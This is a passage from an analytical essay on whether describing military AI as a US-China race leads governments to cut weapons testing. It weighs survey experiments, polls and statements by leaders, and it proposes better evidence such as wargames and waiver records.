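*The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* is good evidence that Chinese specialists watch the United States closely and use its progress to argue for more Chinese effort. It is weaker evidence that American programmes caused China's. AlphaGo was a civilian project, and Chinese experts might have taken up AI after its victory even without the US Third Offset strategy. The articles it studies are public and do not give the PLA's official position, and engineers at defence companies have a reason to call for more spending.

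The articles also do not show how much the PLA tests its weapons. The study warns that states might shorten testing to gain an advantage, but reports no case of China doing so.

### Experiments and polls

A better way to find out what the frame does is to vary it and see whether people choose differently. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, published in 2019 as part of a survey of Americans, describes such an experiment. The researchers told everyone that, according to leading analysts, an AI arms race between the United States and China was beginning. Some people then read a short news article, which came in three versions:

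- one urged heavy investment to stay ahead of China and quoted a security official;
- one warned that a race could increase the risk of a catastrophic war and quoted Elon Musk;
- one gave the same warning but quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking on using AI for the good of everyone.

The call to stay ahead of China had little effect. The warning with the Musk quotation reduced agreement with more military AI investment by 27%, while the Hawking version had no clear effect. People's answers about investment and cooperation were almost unrelated, so they didn't treat the two as opposites.

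The experiment cannot measure the effect of the race frame, because every participant had already read that a race was beginning. That may also be why the call to stay ahead added so little. In addition, the experiment asked members of the public about spending, whereas this section concerns officials' decisions about testing. A wargame could study those decisions more directly. Teams of officers would get the same intelligence about a rival and the same untested weapon, but only half the teams would read a briefing describing the situation as a race. The organisers would then compare how much testing the two groups ordered.

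Later polls show that many Americans accept the premise of a race. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) reports that 72% of 2,000 people rated the importance of American leadership in AI at least 6 out of 10. But 22% told the Pew Research Center (2026) in June that it was not too important or not at all important.

Accepting the race frame does not seem to make people give up on safety. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports a March 2025 poll in which most registered voters wanted to keep America's lead in AI, and most also preferred stricter rules at home even if these made American companies less competitive. But poll respondents can easily favor both speed and safety, while a general with a deadline may have to choose between them.

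### Race language and actual safety

Leaders talk about a race. In a speech at SpaceX in January 2026, Hegseth said that the Pentagon had been running a "peacetime science fair" while possible enemies ran a "wartime arms race", according to The Daily Signal's *Hegseth Declares War on Pentagon Bureaucracy*. In 2018 Xi told China's leaders to "occupy the high ground" in core AI technologies, as Abiri recounts.

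There is also evidence that governments loosened rules while describing AI as a race. Trump cancelled Biden's main AI order in 2025 and called its requirements a threat to American technological leadership. China dropped a general licensing requirement from its 2023 rules on generative AI, and some scholars think it did so to help its companies compete. Both cases concern civilian AI, and scholars infer China's motive from public statements because Beijing does not publish its internal debates.

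Showing that the frame makes military AI less safe would also require evidence that officials tested less because they believed they were in a race, and that systems failed more often as a result. Hegseth's strategy comes closest to showing the first, since it uses the race as a reason to remove obstacles, including those in testing. But he had cut the Pentagon's testing office eight months earlier, and he also wanted to save money and reduce bureaucracy, so he might have done the same without a Chinese rival. He abolished three more bodies in the SpaceX speech, but they dealt with innovation and technology policy, not weapons safety.

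Politicians who see AI as a race can also conclude that it needs safeguards. In his farewell address in January 2025, Biden said that America, not China, must lead the world in AI, and warned of new threats if AI had no safeguards. Trump and Xi discussed human control of military AI while their governments were competing over chips.

The waiver notices that Congress now receives could provide better evidence. The case against the race frame would be much stronger if officials cite China's progress to justify skipping a review and those weapons later have more faults than similar ones that were reviewed.
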